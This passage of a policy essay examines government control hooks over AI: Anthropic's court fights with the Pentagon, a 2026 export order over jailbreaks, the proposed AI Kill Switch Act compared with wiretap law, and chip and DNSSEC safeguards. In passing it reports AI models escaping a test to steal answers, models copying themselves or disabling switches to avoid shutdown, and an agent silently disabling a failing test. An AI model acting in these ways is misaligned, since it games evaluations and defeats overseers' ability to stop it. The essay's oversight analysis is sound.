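Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Lin ruled on Section 3252 on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 on the 2018 law on 25 September.

| | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm, under the law | "an adversary" | "any person" |
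| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Left the exclusion in place |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gave two main reasons to think that Claude posed a risk. One was that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The other was the dispute over the military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

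Anthropic does train restrictions into Claude. It blocks help with making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it trains Claude to follow written principles about matters such as privacy and political freedom. The refusal discussed in the California ruling is less dramatic than the majority's summary might suggest. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This shows that a supplier's restrictions can get in the way of legitimate government work, but it is weaker evidence of how Claude Gov, which has different restrictions, would behave in a war.

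The majority also answered the point about the missing kill switch. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and Bot Mutiny quotes the court as saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon could keep a copy that Anthropic can't touch, but that copy would fall further behind with every release. To stay up to date, the Pentagon has to keep accepting models that Anthropic has trained, so the lack of live access protects only the copy it already has.

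At the May hearing, both judges who later formed the majority dwelt on how hard AI models are to predict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". They are right, but unpredictability would justify excluding every advanced AI model, so it can't explain why the Pentagon should exclude Anthropic's in particular.

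The legal disagreement was mostly about the word "manipulate". Under the 2018 law, a product poses a supply chain risk if somebody might sabotage it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to, among other things, disrupt it or deny its function. The majority gave "manipulate" a dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange or control something skilfully, which doesn't require bad motives. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought they didn't matter.

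Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". That quotation comes from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but Bot Mutiny describes the dissent in much the same way.)

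Henderson pointed out that under the majority's reading, a supplier that openly enforces a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product, not merely at risk of doing so. She also worried about Anthropic's replacement, which would know that refusing the Secretary's demands could get it labelled a threat to national security.

The history of the law seems to favour Henderson. When Congress passed it, lawmakers' main examples were Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's best textual argument is probably that the 2018 law covers "any person", whereas the older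 one covers only "an adversary".

Lin and the majority also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Michael wrote his memo only after Hegseth had announced the result. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered milder measures, as the law requires. The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model while it defended the designation.

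The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because the company advocated AI regulation. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. In April it had declined to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

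The two rulings are compatible, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Neither court would force the Pentagon to buy Claude. The government conceded in the California case that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion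 remains in force until the full court acts.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. The government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who wasn't a US national, whether they were inside or outside the US.

The government didn't publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's description of it and on press reports that it came from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about reported jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safety controls. Anthropic considered these weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them.

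Both sides could have a point. The same jailbreak matters more in a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Earlier in the year, Axios had reported in *Anthropic* that heads of US agencies were scrambling to protect their systems from cyberattacks that used Mythos. If officials believed that foreign hackers could now get past the safeguards, a quick suspension would be a reasonable precaution, even if it later proved unnecessary.

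But nationality doesn't reliably predict who will misuse a jailbreak, because American criminals can use one too. The order probably took this form because of the powers the Commerce Department has. According to Just Security, the likely basis was a 2018 export-control law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

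Although the order was about foreigners, Americans lost access too, most likely because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its customers' nationalities. A payment card and an internet address suggest where someone banks or lives, but not their nationality. A business account might serve hundreds of employees, and a product built on Claude might serve people Anthropic knows nothing about. If a million foreigners used the models and a nationality check wrongly passed one in 1,000 of them (both figures are invented), a thousand people would still have access in violation of the order. Shutting everyone out was crude, but it was the only quick way to be certain of complying.

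Access returned about three weeks later, and how to judge the suspension depends on why. If Anthropic had fixed the jailbreaks by then, the suspension did roughly what a safety measure should do. If officials relented while the same jailbreaks still worked, the danger was probably less urgent than they had thought. If Anthropic conceded something unrelated, that would suggest officials had used the order as leverage. In June it was hard for outsiders to tell which of these had happened, because the government published neither its reasons nor the steps Anthropic had to take.

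The secrecy also encouraged speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Just Security found it unclear why the order didn't cover other companies' models, and noted that the administration had until then boasted of its hands-off approach to AI exports. These facts are suspicious but don't prove that motive, because the order might equally have followed from something officials had learned about these two models.

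### Trained restrictions and account switches

Anthropic had no read, write or stop access in the Pentagon's classified systems. The government and two appeals judges still thought the company held power over the military, because it had decided what Claude learned before handing it over. This seems to describe AI development accurately. Removing a supplier's live access protects a customer against interference, but the model's weights still reflect the supplier's training choices.

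That power isn't an oversight hook, because Anthropic would have it even if nobody had ever built a probe, a log or an off-switch. The record also contains no example of Anthropic abusing it. Neither court found that the company had hidden a restriction, sabotaged a model or interrupted an operation. The contract stated both bans openly. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't restrict a military in this way is objecting to the purpose of the restrictions, not to their use for something else.

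People who worry about control might be more concerned about the Pentagon. It runs its own copy of Claude, which nobody at Anthropic monitors, and it wanted to remove two of the remaining limits on its use. It may never have planned to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, but the ruling still makes it harder for the next supplier to refuse, and Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A supplier's willingness to refuse is one of the few checks on a government that can run a powerful model in secret, although that check was never very secure because it depends on a company's conscience.

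The June order is a clearer case of compelled use, and it involved stop access. The switch itself was ordinary. Any company that sells a service over the internet can close an account when a customer stops paying, and can shut down a product it no longer wants to offer. Anthropic didn't need anything like OpenAI's Control Room to comply. Even if the order was pure retaliation, it would be an abuse of government power carried out through a billing-department tool, and a ban on safety hooks wouldn't have prevented it. (Lawmakers have proposed shutdown powers designed specifically for AI, which would be a different matter.)

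The switch worked because Anthropic ran the two models on servers it could control or direct. If Anthropic's account of the classified systems is correct, the same order couldn't have disabled the Pentagon's copy of Claude. No order can recall weights that a company has published, either. A government that wants the power to stop an AI service therefore has reason to prefer that the public use hosted models, and to keep its own copy that nobody else can stop.

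Together, the government's demands fit that preference. In February it complained that Claude was too restricted for the military, and in June that other people could bypass Claude's restrictions too easily. These complaints are consistent if the government trusts itself more than it trusts foreigners, as most governments do. Believers in the inevitability claim would also predict them, since a state that wants AI to obey it and refuse everyone else is asking for control. But two disputes between one company and one administration are weak evidence of a general tendency, especially as different departments seem to have made the demands for different reasons.

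It is also hard to know how typical these disputes are. The public learned the details of the first because Anthropic sued, and heard of the second because the company announced it and customers lost their service. The public would probably not have heard about a supplier that quietly accepted "all lawful uses", or about a private Commerce Department letter that affected only a few foreign customers.

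## Wiretap law and AI shutdown bills compared

The government probably based its June order on an export law that Congress hadn't written for shutting down chatbots. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would create a shutdown power specifically for AI and require the largest AI companies to keep a working switch. Congress has made an industry build in access for the authorities before, in the 1994 wiretap law. That law has had three decades to drift from its purpose, and it contains a protection that the AI bill lacks.

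### What the wiretap law requires

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, known as CALEA, came from the FBI's fear that digital phone networks would make wiretaps impossible. Under it, a phone company must be able to:

- isolate one customer's calls and let the authorities intercept them as they happen, without including anyone else's
- provide information about who is calling whom, if it is reasonably available
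- deliver both in a form that the authorities can send to their own premises
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting communications that the authorities have no permission to intercept

CALEA requires carriers to make wiretaps possible, but law enforcement agencies still need a court order or other lawful authorisation to listen. The law also bars these agencies from dictating how carriers design their equipment.

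One section, 47 U.S.C. 1004, restricts use of the hook by requiring a carrier to ensure that an interception on its switching premises can start only with lawful authorisation and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". Even with a valid order, an FBI agent therefore can't start the tap from the Bureau's offices. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules also require the carrier to record each interception, including which employee was responsible.

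This is a simple form of split authority, and it gives the carrier a chance to notice a forged or faulty order. It does less against intruders, because they don't go through the carrier's employees. In January 2025, after Salt Typhoon, the FCC ruled that the section also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. In November 2025, 31 years after Congress passed CALEA, the FCC withdrew that ruling under new leadership, saying it had misread the law.

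CALEA requires a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages only if the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. This makes the law more restrained on encryption than its critics sometimes suggest. Congress wrote it while the government was still promoting Clipper and could have required carriers to keep everyone's keys, but chose not to.

### How far the wiretap law spread

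CALEA originally covered phone companies and exempted "information services" such as email. In 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. The agency relied on a clause that let it include services replacing a substantial part of local telephone service. Universities and other groups sued, and a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the extension in 2006.

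An agency brought a large new industry under the law without another vote in Congress, which looks like function creep. But Congress had written the clause for roughly this situation, and the purpose was still authorised wiretapping. The FBI spent much of the 2010s arguing for a law covering messaging apps, without success. CALEA therefore expanded a long way once, and then further expansion met political resistance, which counts against the view that such laws must keep growing.

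A chatbot would most likely count as an information service, so CALEA probably doesn't require its provider to build in a way to wiretap it. Courts can still demand stored conversations, as they have from OpenAI.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text that Lieu published, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

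The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would have to update the bill's definitions of a covered company and a covered system every year. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for national security, but it sets no upper or lower bound. The FCC took eleven years to extend CALEA to broadband, while an official could extend this bill's requirements to smaller companies at the first annual update.

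Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The power to suspend particular users is the easiest to turn into a control hook. It applies to any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as risking a serious incident, or even just "a violation of law or the terms of service". Companies write their own terms of service, which often forbid a great deal. To suspend a pattern of use, a company must also be able to recognise it, so this form of stop access requires read access too, with the same risk that someone uses it to target dissidents instead of hackers.

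The bill seems to let the Secretary order such suspensions only in an emergency. At other times, it requires only that the company be able to carry them out. Still, a company that receives a list of troublesome accounts from its regulator might suspend them without a formal order.

Abuse of this power would also be harder to notice than a full shutdown of a popular model, which millions of people would know about within minutes. If a dozen accounts stop working, their owners may assume they broke a rule, much as the target of a wiretap hears nothing unusual on the line.

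### What would count as an incident

An emergency order requires the Secretary to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
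- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after they became aware of it.

Only the clause on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. The other clauses omit one for good reason, since waiting for ten deaths would be too late and a model that hides from its monitors may be dangerous before it hurts anyone. But this makes the definition of a covered incident very broad. A coding agent that disables a failing test without mentioning it has arguably concealed an action from a monitor. If that counts, covered incidents would probably be common, and the Secretary would nearly always have grounds for some kind of order.

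The definition of lost control is also unclear when a developer and an operator want different things. One of its examples is a system that behaves contrary to an instruction from its "developer or operator" in a high-stakes context. If the Pentagon told Claude to help with a task that Anthropic had trained it to refuse, and Claude refused, it would be doing what its developer intended but disobeying its operator. A court might well decide that a planned refusal isn't a loss of control, but an official could use the wording to treat a safety restriction as an incident.

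The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which leaves a gap. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed this. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others. Lawyers could argue that the test ended once the models got out, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. It would be better for the bill to settle this in advance than for lawyers to argue about it during an attack.

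### Orders, fines and appeals

Before ordering action, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The action must be proportionate to the incident. It "may include" any of the four required powers, which suggests that other measures are also possible. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell affected users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance and report to Congress.

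A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force during that time and while the request is pending, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no date on which an order expires. The same court declined to suspend the Pentagon's March decision to exclude Anthropic and didn't rule on it until September. A similar delay could ruin a company with only one model.

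The bill does not let users appeal the order themselves, so a hospital that relied on the model would depend on the company to fight it.

Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The $20 million maximum is about fifteen times the covered system's daily revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, but less than a day's revenue for one that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the system. The maximum fine would therefore deter the smallest covered companies most, although the government could also go to court to enforce an order.

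| | CALEA | AI Kill Switch Act, as published by Lieu |
|---|---|---|
| Type of access | Read | Stop, which in practice needs some read access |
| Who authorises its use by the government | A court, or another lawful authority | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Who carries it out | An employee of the carrier | The company, by means it chooses |
| Protection of the hook against unauthorised use | Required | No requirement |
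| How an agency can extend coverage | By finding that a service replaces local phone service | By rewriting the definitions each year |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 a day | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

The obvious reason to leave out a judge is speed, since a model attacking a power grid could do damage before a court holds a hearing. Wiretap law deals with this by letting senior officials approve a wiretap themselves in certain emergencies, but they must apply to a judge within 48 hours and stop if the judge refuses. A shutdown order could work the same way. Under the AI bill, the company has to start the case instead, and the shutdown stays in force while the case is pending.

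### An unsecured switch

Lieu's bill doesn't require a company to secure its switch against unauthorised use. It has no equivalent of CALEA's requirement for lawful authorisation and an employee's involvement, so a company could comply with a switch that one administrator can operate from a laptop. The bill doesn't give the government its own switch, but it doesn't prevent a company from providing one.

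The gap extends to reporting, because sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction is a covered incident but sending a false one doesn't appear to be. If a foreign intelligence service broke in and switched off a model that hospitals and banks depended on, this bill might not require the company to tell the Secretary.

CISA could fill some of this gap when it writes the detailed rules. The bill also directs it to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could cover security. But these would be weaker than CALEA's requirement, and Salt Typhoon showed that even a statutory requirement isn't enough. The omission would be easy to correct, so it may reflect hasty drafting more than any view about who should control shutdowns.

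The public might also struggle to find out how the switch was used. Nonpublic information that companies submit under the bill is exempt from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a shutdown system's weaknesses would help attackers. But the bill could have required the Secretary to publish at least the number of orders and the reasons for them.

### Supporters and doubters

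The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) argues for the bill on the grounds that no law currently requires developers to keep a working way to intervene when their most powerful models misbehave. Supporters include Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants Congress to act before a crisis forces it to, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who compares the switch to a car's brakes and thinks customers will buy more AI if they know it can be stopped. The release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though whether one cabinet member should be able to order its use is a different question.

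The bill would also improve on the secret June order against Anthropic's models, because it names the official responsible, requires a specific finding and makes the company tell users what happened. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar point by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

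However, the bill doesn't repeal the export power, so officials who found the bill's conditions inconvenient could still use the older law. It's also unclear whether the bill would have covered the June case, because a jailbreak is something a user does to a model, and no published evidence shows that these jailbreaks had led to a covered incident. For the rules to restrain officials, Congress would need to make the new procedure exclusive, at least for emergencies of this kind.

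Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill specifies who would trigger it and gives a reasonable list of what it would shut off. The bill is much weaker on when its use would be justified, because it defines an incident broadly.

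Others doubt that the switch would work. Semafor notes that capable models can avoid being turned off if they copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have caught models trying all three. The German broadcaster DW notes that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. If these critics are right, the bill could fail as Clipper did, because the switch would stop obedient models and law-abiding customers but not the systems that prompted the bill.

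As of late November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu as chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in January. If Congress doesn't, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. Other members of Congress have also proposed shutdown bills, including one in the Senate.

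### California and Britain

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill containing a kill switch provision. On 18 September 2026, after a summer of incidents with rogue AI, he issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order asked experts to consider a kill switch but didn't require one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains.

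Two months later they went further. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations that companies develop verified plans for shutting down their models and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals are not yet law. Still, before anyone had built anything, the idea had quickly expanded from a switch for companies to a shutdown the state could order. This change was made publicly and legislators can still reject it, unlike when an official quietly finds a new use for an old tool.

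The UK government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. One difficulty is that the most powerful systems come from the US. Britain could order a company to cut off British users, but a rogue model on American servers would keep running and could still attack British hospitals. A national switch is therefore better at controlling a country's own users than at protecting them from foreign systems. That seems a good reason for a country without leading AI companies to be wary of one.

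### Where to stop an AI system

*AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes many possible points of intervention rather than a single button. They range from the chips and buildings that AI needs, through networks, to the software that lets a model act. Someone has technical control at each level, but it may not be the model's developer. For example, a cloud company might be able to disconnect a chip, and a network operator might be able to block an internet address.

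The effects at any level can be narrow or broad. Disconnecting one chip does far less damage than disconnecting a data centre. Blocking a criminal's access may be enough to stop them misusing a commercial model, but several organisations might have to act together if an agent has escaped without its developer noticing. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding the least disruptive measure that will stop the incident, then working out who controls it and how to reach them.

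A switch that can stop one job also gives its holder less power to abuse than one that can stop a data centre, even if the same official orders both. But using a narrower switch requires more information about what each user or model is doing. A government that could only cut the power wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations, whereas one that could suspend a single user would need somebody to identify that user. Narrower switches therefore reduce the damage from each order but make it easier to single out individuals.

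Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI quickly. Officials would first have to find the hardware, and backup power could then keep it running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide on a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. Klaassen and Frazier worry that who decides is still unsettled, and both complaints seem fair.

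OpenAI's Control Room, which can halt a single job, is a narrow switch that already works. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, and then built up its controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.

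Control Room covers internal research, which is where the Hugging Face breach began and where Lieu's bill is weakest. It also shows that a company can build a precise switch without a law requiring it or government control over it. But OpenAI decides when to use it and could stop using it. A law that required such a system, required testing of it and restricted who could operate it would probably improve safety more than a broad power to shut down a public chatbot.

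### Switches and location checks in chips

Some proposals would put the hook in the hardware. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are.

One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150t kilometres away. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. If the server were in Singapore, that answer could rule out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because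 a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

A smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean a bad connection. The method also fails if somebody extracts the key and leaves it on another device in Singapore.

A location check of this kind is a very limited form of read access, because it gives the exporter a rough distance but not which model the chip is running or what anyone asks it. On-chip licences would give whoever controls them much more power. Under a proposal described on Slashdot in 2024, a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence, and a chip with an expired licence would slow down or stop. The proposal came with a warning that criminals might target this mechanism if it was badly designed.

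Nvidia, which makes most advanced AI chips, rejected built-in kill switches in an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Its chief security officer, David Reber, cited Clipper as an example of how built-in access creates weaknesses that attackers can exploit. He accepted that phones have tools for finding or wiping a lost device, but said these are optional and under the user's control. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected back doors in chips it sold there, and few Chinese customers would want a processor that the US government could turn off.

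The comparison with Clipper works better for licences than for location checks. Like Clipper's master records, a licensing system would concentrate power over many people's machines in one place. Anyone who stole the licence-signing key could keep smuggled chips running, and anyone who could block renewals might disable chips around the world. A location check gives nobody that power unless someone connects it to a switch, for example by making a chip stop when it fails the check. Lawmakers who want only to catch smugglers could forbid that connection, and chip designers could leave out the circuit or firmware it needs.

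The connection would be tempting, because a regulator that finds a smuggled chip in Shanghai can't do much about it otherwise. A switch on the chip would also reach much further than a switch at an AI company. It could stop any model on the chip, including an openly available model that a university runs on its own computers, and it would last as long as the hardware. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Giving customers that choice is consistent with Reber's distinction, but smugglers presumably wouldn't install the software.

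## Designs that limit what the holder of a hook can do

The AI Kill Switch Act would let each company design its own switch. The design matters because a switch that three strangers have to unlock on camera gives its holder much less power than one that an administrator can operate from a laptop. The internet already relies on two systems designed to restrain powerful insiders. If either one made abuse impossible, it would refute the claim that such access always leads to abuse eventually.

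### The internet's root key

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the matching numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers so that computers can detect forgeries. The signatures form a chain, with a single secret key at the top. Anyone who had this root key and could intercept a person's traffic could send them to a fake address that passed the DNSSEC checks.

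ICANN, a non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, looks after the root key through its IANA division. Since 2010 it has used the key at formal ceremonies, usually four a year. Duane Wessels of Verisign, the company that maintains the top-level directory of the DNS, describes the ceremonies in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the current rules.

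1. A month or two ahead, Verisign sends IANA a file containing the everyday signing keys it wants to use in the next quarter.
2. At the ceremony, staff take a sealed device out of a safe in a locked room. The device holds the root key and can destroy it if someone tampers with the casing.
3. Keyholders who don't work for ICANN or Verisign unlock boxes containing smart cards. The device needs three of the seven cards to start.
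4. A Verisign employee reads out a list of words computed from the company's own copy of the file. Everyone compares them with the words on the screen, so nobody can substitute another file.
5. The device signs the everyday keys, and staff carry the signatures out on a USB stick. Each signature lasts at most 21 days.

Because the signatures expire, the operator must keep returning to the keyholders. One of them explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that they also check seals and serial numbers, and that ICANN broadcasts the ceremony live.

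Another seven outsiders hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and restoring it takes five of them. The standard way to do this is to hide the secret s in a polynomial with random coefficients:

f(x) = s + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴

Each person gets one point on the curve, from f(1) to f(7). Five points determine the curve and therefore s, which is f(0). Four points fit every possible s equally well, so four conspirators learn nothing about s. If two people lose their shares, the other five can still recover s, whereas losing either of Clipper's two parts would have destroyed the key.

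A higher threshold makes conspiracy harder but makes the key less available. If each of the seven keyholders is available 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least three will be available 99.5% of the time, but at least five only 85% of the time.

### Sixteen years of ceremonies

The 61st key signing ceremony took place on 30 April 2026, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Nobody has publicly reported misuse of the root key. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a new key took over on schedule on 11 October, though some systems reportedly had problems. The process is slow. ICANN had planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic and new hardware extended the latest interval to eight.

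The ceremonies have had more trouble with access than with abuse. In February 2020, IANA postponed a ceremony because staff had found a fault in one of the safes the day before (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). A locksmith took 20 hours to drill out the lock. Two months later, the pandemic kept the keyholders at home. Under the plan IANA adopted, keyholders posted their keys to California in tamper-evident bags, staff would open the boxes while the keyholders watched online, and the device would produce enough signatures for nine months instead of three (The Register, *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, 2020). IANA had revised its policy earlier that month to allow extra signatures.

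IANA had also considered drilling open the keyholders' boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the cards without their holders present "will shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

This option reveals a weakness, because staff who were willing to break into the safes and boxes could probably use the root key without any keyholder's consent. The boxes stand on the operator's own premises, and the published policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344. The seven keyholders therefore make abuse by the operator conspicuous but not impossible.

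The clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. With about 95% confidence, sixteen years without a known misuse rule out only a yearly risk above 17%, since 0.83^16 is about 0.05. The first root key, which ICANN replaced in 2018 after eight years, is a better counterexample to inevitability. The policy requires staff to destroy old keys, so if nobody misused that key before its destruction, nobody ever will.

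But the root key wasn't built for oversight, and it may be less tempting than a chatbot's logs. It can't reveal anyone's messages, and a forger would still have to intercept the victim's traffic.

Seven independent people give much less protection against a government if they all have to meet on its territory. Both ceremony sites are in the United States, and APNIC's keyholder worries that the government could keep foreign keyholders out. A mailing-list post, *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, proposes moving one of the devices to Singapore or Switzerland.

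### Public logs of website certificates

A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has checked who controls the site's address and issued a certificate for it. Any authority the browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The attack led engineers to create Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates.

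According to the Certificate Transparency project, a certificate authority sends a draft of each certificate to several logs run by independent organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two timestamps. The owner of a website, or a monitoring service, can then search the logs for certificates that the owner never requested.

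A log's operator can't secretly alter old entries, because the log combines them into a single fingerprint. A hash function H turns any file into a short string, and finding two files with the same string is practically impossible. For four certificates a, b, c and d, the log computes

R = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d))).

Changing any certificate changes R. The operator proves that the log contains a by supplying H(b) and H(H(c), H(d)), from which anyone can recompute R. A proof for a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 strings, because 2^30 is about a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, so anyone who kept yesterday's R can catch a deletion.

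The logs themselves fail fairly often. *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* (Ayer) counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Most came from software design, two were caused by cosmic rays, and only one was a security breach. In May 2020, *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) reported that attackers had gained access to the signing key of a log run by the company DigiCert, apparently without realising what they had.

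Böck explains in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* that the breach did little harm because every certificate also needed a timestamp from a different log. Chrome's rules allow for any single log going bad. O'Brien (2020) wrote in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome "cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior", so it prepares for both in the same way. This is also a sensible way to prepare for misbehavior by the people who hold AI hooks.

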